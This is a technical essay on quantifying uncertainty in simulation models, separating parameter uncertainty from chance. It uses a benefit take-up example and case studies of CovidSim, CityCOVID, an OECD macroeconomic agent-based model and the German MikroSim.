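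A more direct test is to simulate many new data sets with parameters drawn from the prior and count how often the 95 per cent intervals contain the true values. This takes little computation with a trained network, which needs no retraining for each data set. Dyer and colleagues object that earlier work on economic models mostly compared single best estimates, which cannot show whether a posterior has the right width.

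### A model of 38 economies

In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) used both neural methods to fit a model of a whole economy. The model simulates households, firms, banks and a government quarter by quarter, with one agent for every 1,000 real ones. They built a version for each of the 38 OECD countries from national accounts, company balance sheets, a survey of household finances and tables of trade between industries.

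Most of the parameters came from such data, from other studies or from assumptions. Wiese and colleagues fitted the seven that seemed to matter most for forecasting. Three were on-off switches in the rules for firms' sales forecasts and prices, and the other four were fractions, such as how far a firm allows for a shortage of workers when it plans production. They fitted these parameters to the average growth rates of GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment from 1990 to early 2013. For each of the eight combinations of switches, they fitted the four fractions using a million samples. They then kept the combination with the smallest error for GDP growth over the same period. In every country, that combination had all three switches off.

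They made forecasts up to three years ahead from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017, with 1,000 runs for each. They compared these with forecasts from two other models. One was an AR(1) model, a simple statistical model that predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's. The other was an earlier agent-based model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) credits with showing that agent-based models can compete with standard macroeconomic models in short-term forecasting. The table gives the reduction in median error compared with the AR(1) model, so a negative number means a larger error.

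| Forecast of | IIASA model, one quarter ahead | IIASA model, three years ahead | Wiese and colleagues, one quarter ahead | Wiese and colleagues, three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3% | −10% | 41% | 62% |
| Inflation | −2% | 2% | 44% | 63% |
| Household consumption | −12% | −22% | 60% | 44% |
| Government consumption | 1% | 0% | 73% | 45% |
| Investment | 30% | 31% | 62% | 58% |

These figures are for neural posterior estimation, and neural ratio estimation gave similar ones. Overall, the new model had smaller errors than the IIASA model in 33 of the 38 countries. For GDP, the version fitted by neural posterior estimation did worse than the IIASA model in France at every horizon and in Italy at all but the shortest. Wiese and colleagues call the improvement highly statistically significant, but their test treats the countries as independent, and many of these economies tend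 to grow and shrink at the same time.

All of this concerns the size of the errors, but a model with small errors can still have forecast intervals that are much too narrow or too wide. Here, reducing 23 years of data to five averages discards information and so probably widens the posterior. Fixing the three switches at their best settings, and most other parameters at single values, leaves out uncertainty and narrows the forecast intervals. The IIASA model leaves out even more parameter uncertainty because it has no free parameters. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) reports 500 runs of the model's Austrian version, which had 8.8 million agents. Those runs could differ only through chance.

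### Emulators

Another way to save runs is to replace the model with an emulator, a fast statistical model that predicts the full model's output from its parameters. The modeller runs the full model at a few hundred well-spread parameter sets and fits the emulator to the results. MCMC can then call the emulator many thousands of times in very little computing time. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the output at a new parameter set from the outputs at the sets already run, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It also provides an uncertainty estimate for each prediction, which grows with the distance from those sets.

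Robertson, Safta and colleagues (2025) fitted CityCOVID this way in *Advancing Calibration for Stochastic Agent-Based Models in Epidemiology with Stein Variational Inference*. CityCOVID is a model of the Covid-19 epidemic in Chicago that public health officials used during the pandemic. It moves 2.6 million simulated people between 1.3 million places on hourly schedules. The researchers fitted four parameters to daily hospitalisations and deaths over 95 days from March to June 2020: the rate of infection on exposure, the time when the first infections arrived, and the probabilities of staying at home and of taking precautions. They ran the model 50 times with different seeds for each of 700 parameter sets, 35,000 runs in all, and averaged the runs for each set. The emulator's median error was 2.5 per cent on parameter sets not used to fit it.

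The MCMC walk took 200,000 steps, which would have required ten million runs of CityCOVID if the full model had been run 50 times per step. In the posterior, a later arrival of the infection was correlated with a higher infection rate, because a late epidemic has to grow faster to produce the same number of hospitalisations. A forecaster would therefore have to draw these two parameters jointly.

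Robertson and colleagues compared MCMC with Stein variational inference, which moves a few hundred parameter sets towards the more probable regions while pushing them apart so that they do not all end up at the peak. The Stein method took about 45 minutes on a laptop and gave much wider posteriors than MCMC, partly because the team had fixed the size of the errors in the data instead of estimating it. When the team ran both sets of draws through CityCOVID itself, the wider set scored slightly better on a measure that rewards both accuracy and a suitable spread. However, the scores covered the same 95 days as the fitting, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of later weeks.

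An emulator makes a forecast too narrow if the modeller treats its predictions as exact. This matters more when there is more data. Suppose an emulator of the household model overstated claims by 2.5 per cent. The forecaster would estimate $\theta$ at about 0.39 when it was 0.40. After a pilot of 20 households, that error is a tenth of the posterior standard deviation. After a pilot of 20,000, it is almost three standard deviations, and the forecaster would be confident of the wrong value. A modeller who allows for the emulator's uncertainty but has made too few runs will instead get a posterior that is too wide.

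Averaging the 50 seeds carries the same risk as averaging simulated pilots. Robertson and colleagues' likelihood includes an error term that can account for some of the chance variation, but it treats each day's error as independent. A few chance infections early in an epidemic can raise the numbers for weeks, so I expect their MCMC posterior to be somewhat too narrow.

*Data Assimilation for Robust UQ within Agent-Based Simulation on HPC Systems* (Spannaus, Moon and colleagues, 2025) proposes using sequential Monte Carlo to update the distribution as new data arrive during an epidemic. This method keeps a collection of possible parameter values and epidemic states, gives more weight to those that agree with the latest data, and from time to time replaces the least plausible with copies of the others. The paper tests the method on a simulated outbreak. However, the published algorithm draws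 a new transmission rate for every contact between two people. High and low draws cancel out, as they do with separate take-up probabilities for each household, so the simulated epidemics will differ too little from one another.

### When judgement replaces data

If the town had no pilot, the council would have to ask people with experience of similar benefits for a plausible range, and the forecaster would have to turn their answers into a distribution. In *Probability bound analysis*, Iskandar (2021) complains that medical modellers often choose a standard distribution for convenience, such as a beta distribution for any parameter between 0 and 1, and have no sure way to check the choice.

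In 2003 UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, began to publish "plausibility bounds" around its estimates of how many people had HIV. It derived them by resampling the data and drawing on experts' opinions about which epidemic curves were possible. The bounds had no exact meaning, and UNAIDS's advisers warned against interpreting them as confidence intervals.

In *Probabilistic Projections of HIV Prevalence Using Bayesian Melding*, Alkema, Raftery and Clark (2007) proposed putting the experts' opinions into the prior instead. They gave uniform distributions to parameters such as the share of the population initially at risk, excluded simulated epidemics that broke limits set by experts, and weighted the rest by how well they matched data from antenatal clinics. For urban Uganda, where prevalence had peaked at about 28 per cent in 1990, the 95 per cent interval for 2010 was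 2 to 7 per cent. Unlike the plausibility bounds, this interval has a stated probability, though it depends on the experts' limits and the model.

### The objection to using probabilities for ignorance

Stepanov and Ferson (2024), in *Agent-based models under uncertainty*, argue that Monte Carlo is suitable for variation but not for lack of knowledge. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A quantity that varies from case to case is different from a quantity with a single value that nobody knows.
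2. Someone who knows only the bounds of a parameter has no reason to consider any value between them more probable than another.
3. Monte Carlo needs a distribution, so the modeller supplies a uniform one, which treats the parameter as if it varied at random.
4. When a model combines several such parameters, the results cluster in the middle. If $A$ is between 0.2 and 0.4 and $B$ is between 0.3 and 0.5, their sum is between 0.5 and 0.9, and nothing in the bounds favours the centre. Independent uniform draws nevertheless put three-quarters of the sums between 0.6 and 0.8.
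5. The output therefore seems more certain than the modeller's knowledge justifies, and extreme results seem too rare.

To a Bayesian, the town's $\theta$ has one fixed value, and a uniform distribution describes what the forecaster knows about it, not random variation in $\theta$. The sums cluster in the middle because many more combinations of $A$ and $B$ give a middling sum than give one near 0.9, which requires both to be near their upper limits. A council that has to set a budget also needs some idea of how probable the extremes are, which bounds alone cannot provide.

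A uniform distribution can imply strong beliefs that the forecaster does not hold. Suppose a forecaster considers every monthly probability of claiming a benefit, from 0 to 1, equally plausible. If each household has 12 independent chances to claim, any monthly probability above 5.6 per cent means that more than half of households will probably claim within the year. The forecaster is therefore 94 per cent sure, before seeing any data, that take-up will exceed half. A uniform distribution for the annual probability would have made the forecaster 50 per cent sure.

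### Ten unknown quantities

With one unknown parameter, a uniform distribution gives almost the same range as the bounds alone. If the council knows only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, the uniform distribution gives a 95 per cent interval of about 25 to 975 claimants, and the bounds give 0 to 1,000. The difference grows when a model combines many unknown parameters.

Suppose a forecast is the sum of ten quantities, and the forecaster knows only that each is between 0 and 1. If the forecaster draws each quantity independently from a uniform distribution, the sum has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10/12}$, or about 0.91. Its 95 per cent range is about 3.2 to 6.8, and the probability that it exceeds 9 is one in 3.6 million. The forecaster's knowledge does not justify such confidence, because the bounds allow any sum from 0 to 10.

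Most of this confidence comes from the assumption of independence. If the ten quantities all took the same uniformly distributed value, the 95 per cent range for their sum would be 0.25 to 9.75, and the probability of a sum above 9 would be 10 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.2 between each pair would raise the standard deviation of the sum from 0.91 to 1.53. The uniform shape matters less. If each quantity were independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the sum would still be between 2 and 8 about 98 per cent of the time.

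The range of 3.2 to 6.8 is reasonable if the ten quantities are unrelated and the forecaster has no idea whether each is high or low. It is much too narrow if they share a cause, for example if they are the take-up rates of ten benefits in an area where people generally distrust the authorities. Stepanov and Ferson are right that the bounds do not justify the narrow range, but a Bayesian can fix this within Monte Carlo by drawing the quantities from a joint distribution with plausible correlations. The range of 0 to 10 is also flawed, because it does not show that a sum of 10 requires every quantity to be at its maximum.

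Stepanov and Ferson tested the alternative in a simulated battle between 60 ships with unreliable radar. Instead of drawing a radar range for each ship, they carried intervals through the model, which then treated a distant ship as both detected and undetected. In a version where ship paths were fixed and every missile hit, the interval method gave 0 to 15 survivors, while Monte Carlo runs gave 1 to 10. Even so, the interval results were not fully reliable, because six ships they listed as sunk survived in some Monte Carlo runs. Stepanov and Ferson concluded that direct intervals are too broad to help with decisions but may be useful for finding a system's outer limits.

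### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, is a compromise between a single distribution and bounds on the parameter alone. For every value $x$, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the parameter is at most $x$. Any distribution that stays within these limits is possible, and the modeller does not choose among them.

Iskandar gives formulas for several common cases. If a parameter has minimum $a$, maximum $b$ and mean $\mu$, then for any $x$ between $\mu$ and $b$ the probability that it is at most $x$ is at least

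$$\frac{x-\mu}{x-a}$$

Suppose the council's experts say that average take-up across similar schemes is 0.4, and the forecaster adopts this as the mean for the town. The probability that take-up is at most 0.8 is then at least 0.4/0.8, or one half. Further information tightens the limits:

| What the forecaster knows about take-up | Probability that it exceeds 0.8 |
|---|---|
| It is between 0 and 1 | 0 to 100% |
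| Its mean is also 0.4 | 0 to 50% |
| Its standard deviation is also 0.1 | 0 to 6% |
| Its full distribution is Beta(9, 13) | 0.03% |

The Beta distribution has nearly the same mean and standard deviation as the row above it, but its shape alone reduces a probability of up to 6 per cent to almost nothing. A forecaster with pilot data has good grounds for using that shape, unlike one who chose it only because it is customary for probabilities.

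To carry p-boxes through a model, Iskandar divides each one into slices, each with a range of parameter values and a known probability. For every combination of slices, a computer searches for the model's smallest and largest outputs, and the results together form a p-box for the outcome. Ten parameters with ten slices each give ten billion combinations, so the method is impractical for a slow model with many uncertain parameters. Iskandar's version also assumes that the parameters are independent, the assumption that caused most of the trouble with the ten quantities.

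Iskandar applied the method to a published comparison of computer-assisted and conventional knee replacement. Seven parameters were poorly known, and the outcome was the net benefit, meaning the value of the extra health minus the extra cost. Monte Carlo draws from standard distributions gave a net benefit between £42,642 and £226,579, so the computer-assisted operation always seemed worthwhile. P-boxes with the same minimum, maximum and mean for each parameter gave a range from a loss of £17,025 to a gain of £290,681. When Iskandar made the parameter ranges ten times wider, the possible loss grew to £10.5 million. The possible loss of £17,025 shows that the favourable verdict depended partly on the chosen distributions. The £10.5 million figure is much harder to use, because the p-box does not show whether such a loss is a serious risk or almost impossible.

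A modeller can also combine the two methods, using ordinary distributions for parameters with good data and p-boxes for the few without. In the town's two-stage model, for instance, the council might have survey data on how many households hear about the benefit but only an expert's range for how many of those claim it. The forecaster would draw the first probability from its posterior and, for each draw, calculate the number of claimants at both ends of the expert's range.

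## Separating parameter uncertainty from chance

The town's forecast has a standard deviation of 103.6 claimants, which combines the forecaster's ignorance of $\theta$ with the unpredictability of individual households. The law of total variance separates the two. With $Y$ for the number of claimants, and with every probability taking the pilot into account,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \theta)\big]$$

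$\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \theta]$ is the average outcome at one parameter value, and its variance over the posterior is the parameter uncertainty. $\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \theta)$ is the variance in the outcome across runs with the same parameter value, and its average over the posterior is the chance variation.

Suppose $\theta$ could only be 0.3 or 0.5, with equal probability. The mean number of claimants would be 300 or 500, each 100 away from the overall mean of 400, so the parameter part of the variance would be $100^2$, or 10,000. For a known $\theta$, the variance of the number of claimants is $1000\,\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 210 at 0.3 and 250 at 0.5. The chance part would be the average of these two variances, 230, and the total variance would be 10,230.

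An outcome's difference from the overall mean is the sum of two differences: the average outcome at its own $\theta$ minus the overall mean, and the outcome minus that average. The second difference averages zero at every value of $\theta$, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total variance.

For the town's actual posterior, Beta(9, 13), the calculation is

$$1000^2 \times 0.01051 + 1000 \times 0.2312 = 10{,}510 + 231 = 10{,}741$$

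About 98 per cent of the variance comes from uncertainty about the parameter, and the rest comes from chance. The standard deviations, which do not add, are 102.5 households for the parameter and 15.2 for chance.

Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, apply the same law to simulations with several estimated components, such as the pattern of customer arrivals at a contact centre. They estimate the system's average performance, which is an expected value, so their chance term shrinks as they average more runs. The council's chance term stays at 231 however many runs it averages, because it needs a predicted value.

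### One household or a thousand

For a single household the shares are reversed. The parameter part of the variance is 0.0105 and the chance part is 0.231, so the parameter contributes about 4 per cent and chance 96 per cent. For $n$ households the parameter part is $n^2 \times 0.01051$, because a change in $\theta$ affects all of them in the same direction. The chance part is $n \times 0.2312$, because one household's unexpected claim often offsets another's unexpected failure to claim.

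| Households in the forecast | Variance from the parameter | Variance from chance | Parameter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0105 | 0.231 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 2.31 | 31% |
| 22 | 5.09 | 5.09 | 50% |
| 100 | 105 | 23 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 10,510 | 231 | 98% |

With a Beta($a$, $b$) posterior, parameter uncertainty accounts for $n/(n+a+b)$ of the variance in a forecast for $n$ households. Here $a+b$ is 22, from the pilot's 20 households plus 2 for the uniform prior. Parameter uncertainty therefore contributes more than chance once the forecast covers more than 22 households, roughly the size of the pilot.

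The shared parameter creates a correlation of only 1/23, or 0.043, between any two households, but this matters because 1,000 households form 499,500 pairs. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warn engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that an analyst who treats ignorance as chance may miss such dependence.

### When households imitate one another

Chance averages out in the town because the households decide independently once $\theta$ is fixed. Suppose instead that they decide in turn and imitate those before them. The first household claims with probability 9/22. If it claims, the second does so with probability 10/23, and otherwise with probability 9/23. Each later household claims with probability

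$$\frac{9 + \text{claims so far}}{22 + \text{decisions so far}}$$

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after an equivalent game in which a player draws a coloured ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that the results of this process have the same distribution as independent decisions with a shared, unknown probability drawn from a beta distribution. The number of claimants in the imitating town therefore also has a mean of 409 and a standard deviation of 103.6. But the forecaster knows the rule exactly, so all of the variance is chance variation.

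The share of claimants settles as more households decide, but according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the value it approaches is random. A few early claims can push take-up towards 60 per cent, and a few early refusals can push it towards 25 per cent. This variation would remain even if the town had more households.

The two explanations give the same forecast for one town but different forecasts for the total across 100 such towns. If all 100,000 households share one unknown $\theta$, the standard deviation of the total is about 10,250. If the rule is known and households imitate only others in their own town, the standard deviation is about 1,040, because high counts in some towns offset low counts in others.

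Real imitation is unlikely to follow this rule, and its effect depends on how far it spreads. If the town had 50 streets of 20 households, and people copied only their own street, the standard deviation would be 21. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested the effect of imitation on 14,341 people who could download unknown songs. Only some participants could see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success both more unequal and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did badly. Chance can therefore matter in a model with interacting agents even when the population is large, so the modeller has to measure its effect.

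### Measuring the two parts with repeated runs

One run per parameter draw is enough to estimate the forecast distribution, but not to split its variance between parameter uncertainty and chance, because both contribute to the difference between any two runs. The usual solution is a nested design, in which the modeller draws many parameter sets and makes $K$ runs with each, using different seeds. The variance among runs that share a parameter set, averaged over all the sets, estimates the variance due to chance.

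The variance between the sets' averages seems to measure parameter uncertainty, but it is too large. Each average comes from only $K$ runs and so still contains some chance variation. In *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, Zhang and Chen (2026) prove that the expected excess is exactly the chance variation divided by $K$, so the modeller has to subtract it:

$$\text{parameter part} = \text{variance between averages} - \frac{\text{average variance within sets}}{K}$$

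With ten runs per draw, the correction for the town's total is only 23 out of about 10,533. But for a single household, the uncorrected estimate would be 0.0336 instead of 0.0105, and the parameter would appear to cause 14 per cent of the variance instead of 4. If the parameter's contribution is small and there are few draws, the corrected estimate can be negative, which means only that there were too few runs to measure that contribution.

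Two runs per parameter draw are enough in principle. The runs share only their parameters, so their covariance across draws equals the variance due to parameter uncertainty. This works badly when that variance is small, because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

Without the correction, the modeller needs many runs per draw to keep the excess small, which leaves fewer draws. Zhang and Chen give a formula for the best compromise. With 100,000 runs, it gives about 26,500 draws with just under four runs each for the town's total, but only 265 draws with 378 runs each for a single household. With the correction, the number of runs per draw can stay small even as the total number of runs grows, as *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016) points out.

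Health economists often said that their simulations of thousands of individual patients were too slow for a full analysis of parameter uncertainty. In *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Level Simulation Models*, O'Hagan, Stevenson and Madan (2007) used the algebra of nested designs to estimate the variance due to parameter uncertainty from smaller runs. They reported that this typically cuts computing by a factor of at least 20, which can make a full analysis feasible.

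### Attributing the spread to individual parameters

Variance-based sensitivity analysis applies the law again to divide the parameter part among the parameters. The first-order Sobol' index of parameter $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \theta_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned the parameter's exact value. An interaction is variance that arises only from parameters in combination. A parameter's total index adds its interactions to its first-order index.

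In the two-stage version of the town, a household hears about the benefit with probability $a$ and then claims with probability $c$. Suppose that separate evidence gives $a$ a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and $c$ a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The variance of the number of claimants then divides as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hearing, $a$ | 625 | 6% |
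| Probability of claiming, $c$ | 9,216 | 91% |
| Interaction of $a$ and $c$ | 36 | 0.4% |
| Chance | 230 | 2% |

The council should therefore find out more about $c$ first. But the ranking depends on the parameters' distributions as well as the model. If the standard deviation of $a$ were 0.10, its share would rise from 6 to 21 per cent with no change to the model. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, compared several methods on three environmental models and found that the choice of parameter ranges was particularly critical for all three models.

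This division also requires the parameters to be independent. If the pilot were the only evidence, $a$ and $c$ would be correlated. Learning $a$ would then also provide information about $c$, so the forecaster could not assign them separate shares that add up to the whole.

### CovidSim

CovidSim, a model of individual people developed at Imperial College London, played an important role in persuading the British government to try to suppress Covid-19 in spring 2020. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) examined how strongly CovidSim's forecasts of deaths depended on uncertain parameters.

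The input files contain 940 parameters, counting each entry in a list separately. Many had no role in the Covid-19 simulations, including numerous vaccination parameters. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers varied 60 parameters in three exploratory studies on interventions, the disease and the geography of contacts. They chose values adaptively rather than at random, starting with one value for each parameter and fitting a polynomial to the model's output. They then tried further values and added more wherever the polynomial predicted the output worst. They kept the 19 parameters for which this method had added values at least once.

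For the main analysis they made 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. A full grid with just three values for each of the 19 parameters would have needed 1.2 billion. They gave each parameter an independent uniform distribution, with limits based on data or expert opinion:

| Parameter | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Community contacts under social distancing, relative to normal | 0.25 | 0.15–0.35 |
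| Delay before isolating cases (days) | 1 | 0.5–3.5 |
| Duration of case isolation (days) | 7 | 4.5–9.5 |
| Delay before household quarantine (days) | 1 | 0.5–3.5 |
| Length of household quarantine (days) | 14 | 11.5–16.5 |
| Household compliance with quarantine | 0.50 | 0.50–0.90 |
| Latent period, between infection and becoming infectious (days) | 4.59 | 3–6 |
| Share of infected people with symptoms | 0.66 | 0.40–0.80 |
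| Infectiousness with symptoms, relative to without | 1.5 | 1–2 |
| Household attack rate | 0.14 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Exponent applied to contact rates by age | 1 | 0.25–4 |

The other eight parameters were rates of contact or attendance, such as how often people with symptoms still go to work or school. Each ranged from 20 per cent below its default to 20 per cent above.

Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. Distancing and closures began when weekly intensive care admissions rose above one threshold and stopped when admissions fell below another. The researchers also fixed $R_0$, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

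| | Strict scenario | Loose scenario |
|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Admissions that start and stop the measures | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Average relative spread of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Average relative spread of forecast deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Ratio of output spread to input spread | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Variance due to the three most influential parameters | about 50% | about 67% |
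| Variance due to all 19, without interactions | just under 80% | about 90% |

The paper describes the ratio of 3.13 as a magnification of up to 300 per cent, meaning that the output's relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was about three times that of the average input. The ratio depends on how many uncertain inputs a model combines, so this result does not show that CovidSim is unusually fragile. A program that only multiplied 19 independent inputs with this spread would have a ratio of about 5.

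The three most influential parameters were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before isolating cases, and the latent period, which mattered mainly at the start of the epidemic. Government policy can influence the first two but not the third, according to CWI (2021), the Dutch research institute where Edeling worked.

In the strict scenario, Imperial's original report had forecast 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The mean of the new distribution was about twice that, and its upper tail extended to five or six times as many. Part of the higher mean may come from the parameter ranges, which were not all centred on the default values. For example, the delay before isolating cases averaged two days instead of the default of one.

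To check the role of chance, Edeling and colleagues held the parameters fixed and made 81 runs with different seeds. The results varied much less than in the main analysis, so they kept the seeds fixed in that analysis. They caution that chance may be important for diseases with few cases, such as measles. Their check measured chance variation at only one set of parameter values, but the law of total variance requires the average over all sets.

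Even with 19 uncertain parameters, the forecast distributions did not match recorded UK deaths. The strict scenario clearly predicted too few. The loose scenario did better, but in both scenarios the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at first, which suggests that the real epidemic began earlier than the model assumed. Setting the intensive-care thresholds from actual admissions did not remove the mismatch. CovidSim also did not explicitly simulate infections in hospitals and care homes, where much of the spread occurred. The paper stresses that Imperial's team had not claimed that its parameter values would reproduce the deaths of the following months. But the mismatch shows that a wide forecast distribution can still miss the outcome if its width reflects only parameter uncertainty.

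### Half a million runs of a German microsimulation

CovidSim's parameters had wide ranges because nobody had measured many of them well. *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (Dumont, Alsaloum and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, studied MikroSim, a model with parameters estimated from a very large survey. MikroSim simulates more than 80 million artificial residents of Germany year by year. The researchers varied its employment rules and projected the 36 districts of one state, Rhineland-Palatinate, to 2040.

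They treated modelling decisions as further uncertain inputs. They estimated the employment rules with either a regression or a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. They also varied which personal characteristics the rules used, which survey years the rules came from, and whether to keep adjusting the rules to match past local figures. For the regressions, they drew ten sets of coefficients from their sampling distribution. Including different random seeds and two migration scenarios, they ran the model 518,000 times, with each run taking 80 minutes on average.

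The table gives first-order shares of the variance across the model's outputs for 2040. It omits the simplest rules, which used only age, sex and previous employment.

| Source | Median share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the rules to local figures | 22% | 56% |
| Survey years | 10% | 30% |
| Regression or random forest | 5% | 20% |
| Chance in employment | 4% | 53% |
| Characteristics used | 3% | 17% |
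| Sampling error in the coefficients | 0.4% | 3% |
| Chance elsewhere in the model | 0.2% | 6% |
| Migration scenario | 0.1% | 93% |

Sampling error had little effect because the survey covered 0.7 per cent of all German households. Switching from the 2012–2015 survey to the 2016–2019 one had a much larger effect. The coefficients' standard errors therefore understate how uncertain the rules for 2040 are, because they account for sampling error within one period but not for changes in behaviour between periods.

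As in the household example, chance was negligible for the state as a whole but important for small groups of people and in small districts such as Zweibrücken, which has 34,000 inhabitants.

The share of variation attributed to each modelling decision depends on which alternatives the researchers tried. When Dumont and colleagues included the simplest rules, the median share for the choice of characteristics rose from 3 to 46 per cent. Weighting every alternative equally also amounts to a prior that they are equally plausible, and few modellers would believe that of the simplest rules. Still, an interval based only on coefficients and seeds would have left out most of the variation between reasonable versions of this model.

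### Is the boundary fixed?

The household model counts every difference between households as chance. Suppose the pilot also recorded which households had children, and that 6 of the 10 with children claimed but only 2 of the 10 without. The forecaster could then estimate a separate probability for each group, with posteriors Beta(7, 5) and Beta(3, 9). For a single household whose group is known, the variance changes as follows, averaged over the two groups:

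| Model | Variance from parameters | Variance from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probability for everyone | 0.011 | 0.231 | 0.242 |
| One probability for each group | 0.017 | 0.199 | 0.215 |

Some of the chance variation has become a predictable difference between families and other households, but parameter uncertainty has grown because each probability is now estimated from ten pilot households instead of twenty. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification methods, describes this as the typical result of adding information about each case. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can turn apparent noise into structured variation.

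Researchers disagree about where this process ends. *Position* (2025) describes two schools. One counts as chance whatever the best model of a chosen type cannot predict, and the other counts only what no possible model could predict from the available information. On the stricter definition, part of the household model's 231 is ignorance, since the forecaster could have asked about children. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen take a practical view and treat uncertainty as chance if the modeller sees no prospect of reducing it.

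A committee on earthquake hazards recommended separating parameter uncertainty from chance throughout an analysis. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty* observes that handling uncertainty would then take up much of the effort, perhaps most of it. A council setting next year's budget for one town can ignore the distinction, because it needs the same reserve whether the spread comes from an unknown $\theta$ or from imitation. A national government adding up 100 towns needs the distinction, because its standard deviation would be about 10,250 if the spread comes from an unknown $\theta$ that the towns share, and about 1,040 if it comes from imitation. The government can choose which uncertainties to call chance, but it still has to identify correctly which ones the towns share.

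Classifying uncertainty as ignorance does not guarantee that more data of the same kind will reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example in which unlimited data from one source teach the forecaster nothing, while a single observation from another source removes the uncertainty.

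## When more data should narrow a forecast

Uncertainty about the take-up probability causes almost all of the spread in the town's forecast, so the council might consider paying for a larger pilot. If the model is right, more data will narrow the forecast on average. How much it narrows depends on what the data measure, and an unexpected result can widen it.

### Why data help on average

Let $y$ be the data that the forecaster already has and $z$ the results of a planned study. The law of total variance, which separated parameter uncertainty from chance in the number of claimants, also applies to the parameter itself:

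$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid y, z) \mid y\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[\theta \mid y, z] \mid y\big)$$

The left side is the current variance. The first term on the right is the variance that will remain after the study, averaged over the study's possible results. The second term is the variance of the future posterior mean. Because the second term cannot be negative, the average remaining variance cannot exceed the current variance. *BAM* (2022), a paper on learning in changing conditions, uses this argument to prove that ignoring some past observations cannot reduce the expected posterior variance.

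The equation also gives the expected reduction in variance, which equals the variance of the future posterior mean. On average, data reduce the variance most when they are likely to move the best estimate a long way, and not at all when they cannot move it.

The smallest possible study surveys one more household. The town's current belief, Beta(9, 13), has a variance of 0.01051. There is a 9/22 probability that the household claims, in which case the belief becomes Beta(10, 13), with a variance of 0.01024. If it does not claim, the belief becomes Beta(9, 14), with a variance of 0.00992. The probability-weighted average of these two variances is 0.01005.

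The same proof works if we replace $\theta$ with the number of claimants. The part of its uncertainty due to chance has the same expected value before and after the study, so the whole expected reduction comes from parameter uncertainty.

The proof averages over possible results using the probabilities that the forecaster's own model and prior give them. A forecaster with a wrong model or an overconfident prior will get surprising results more often than these probabilities imply, so the proof's guarantee does not apply.

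### Results that widen a forecast

Suppose an official is confident that few households will claim, and represents this belief as Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.090. If the first household claims, the belief becomes Beta(2, 9), and the mean rises to 0.18 and the standard deviation to 0.111. The standard deviation of the forecast for 1,000 households also rises, from 91 claimants to 112.

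The variance of a beta distribution with mean $\mu$ is $\mu(1-\mu)/(a+b+1)$. The extra observation raises the denominator from 11 to 12, but the surprising result moves the mean towards one half, which raises the numerator from 0.090 to 0.149. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, point out the same effect in a beta model of how often AI systems succeed at test items. The official gave the surprising result a probability of 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of cases, the standard deviation would have fallen to 0.083. Averaged over both outcomes, the variance falls from 0.0082 to 0.0074, as the proof requires.

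Data can also widen a belief by leaving two distant values equally plausible. Suppose a researcher starts with a uniform prior on $\theta$ and records only whether pairs of neighbouring households made different decisions. The probability of a difference is $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is 0.18 both when $\theta$ is 0.1 and when it is 0.9. If 18 per cent of many thousands of pairs differ, the researcher can be sure that $\theta$ is close to one of these values but cannot tell which. The standard deviation of $\theta$ rises from 0.29 under the uniform prior to 0.40.

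$\theta$ and $1-\theta$ fit the data equally well whatever share of the pairs differ, so the posterior mean stays at 0.5. The expected variance therefore does not fall, even though the researcher has excluded almost every value of $\theta$, which makes variance a poor measure of learning here. A single record of an actual household that claimed would make 0.9 nine times as probable as 0.1.

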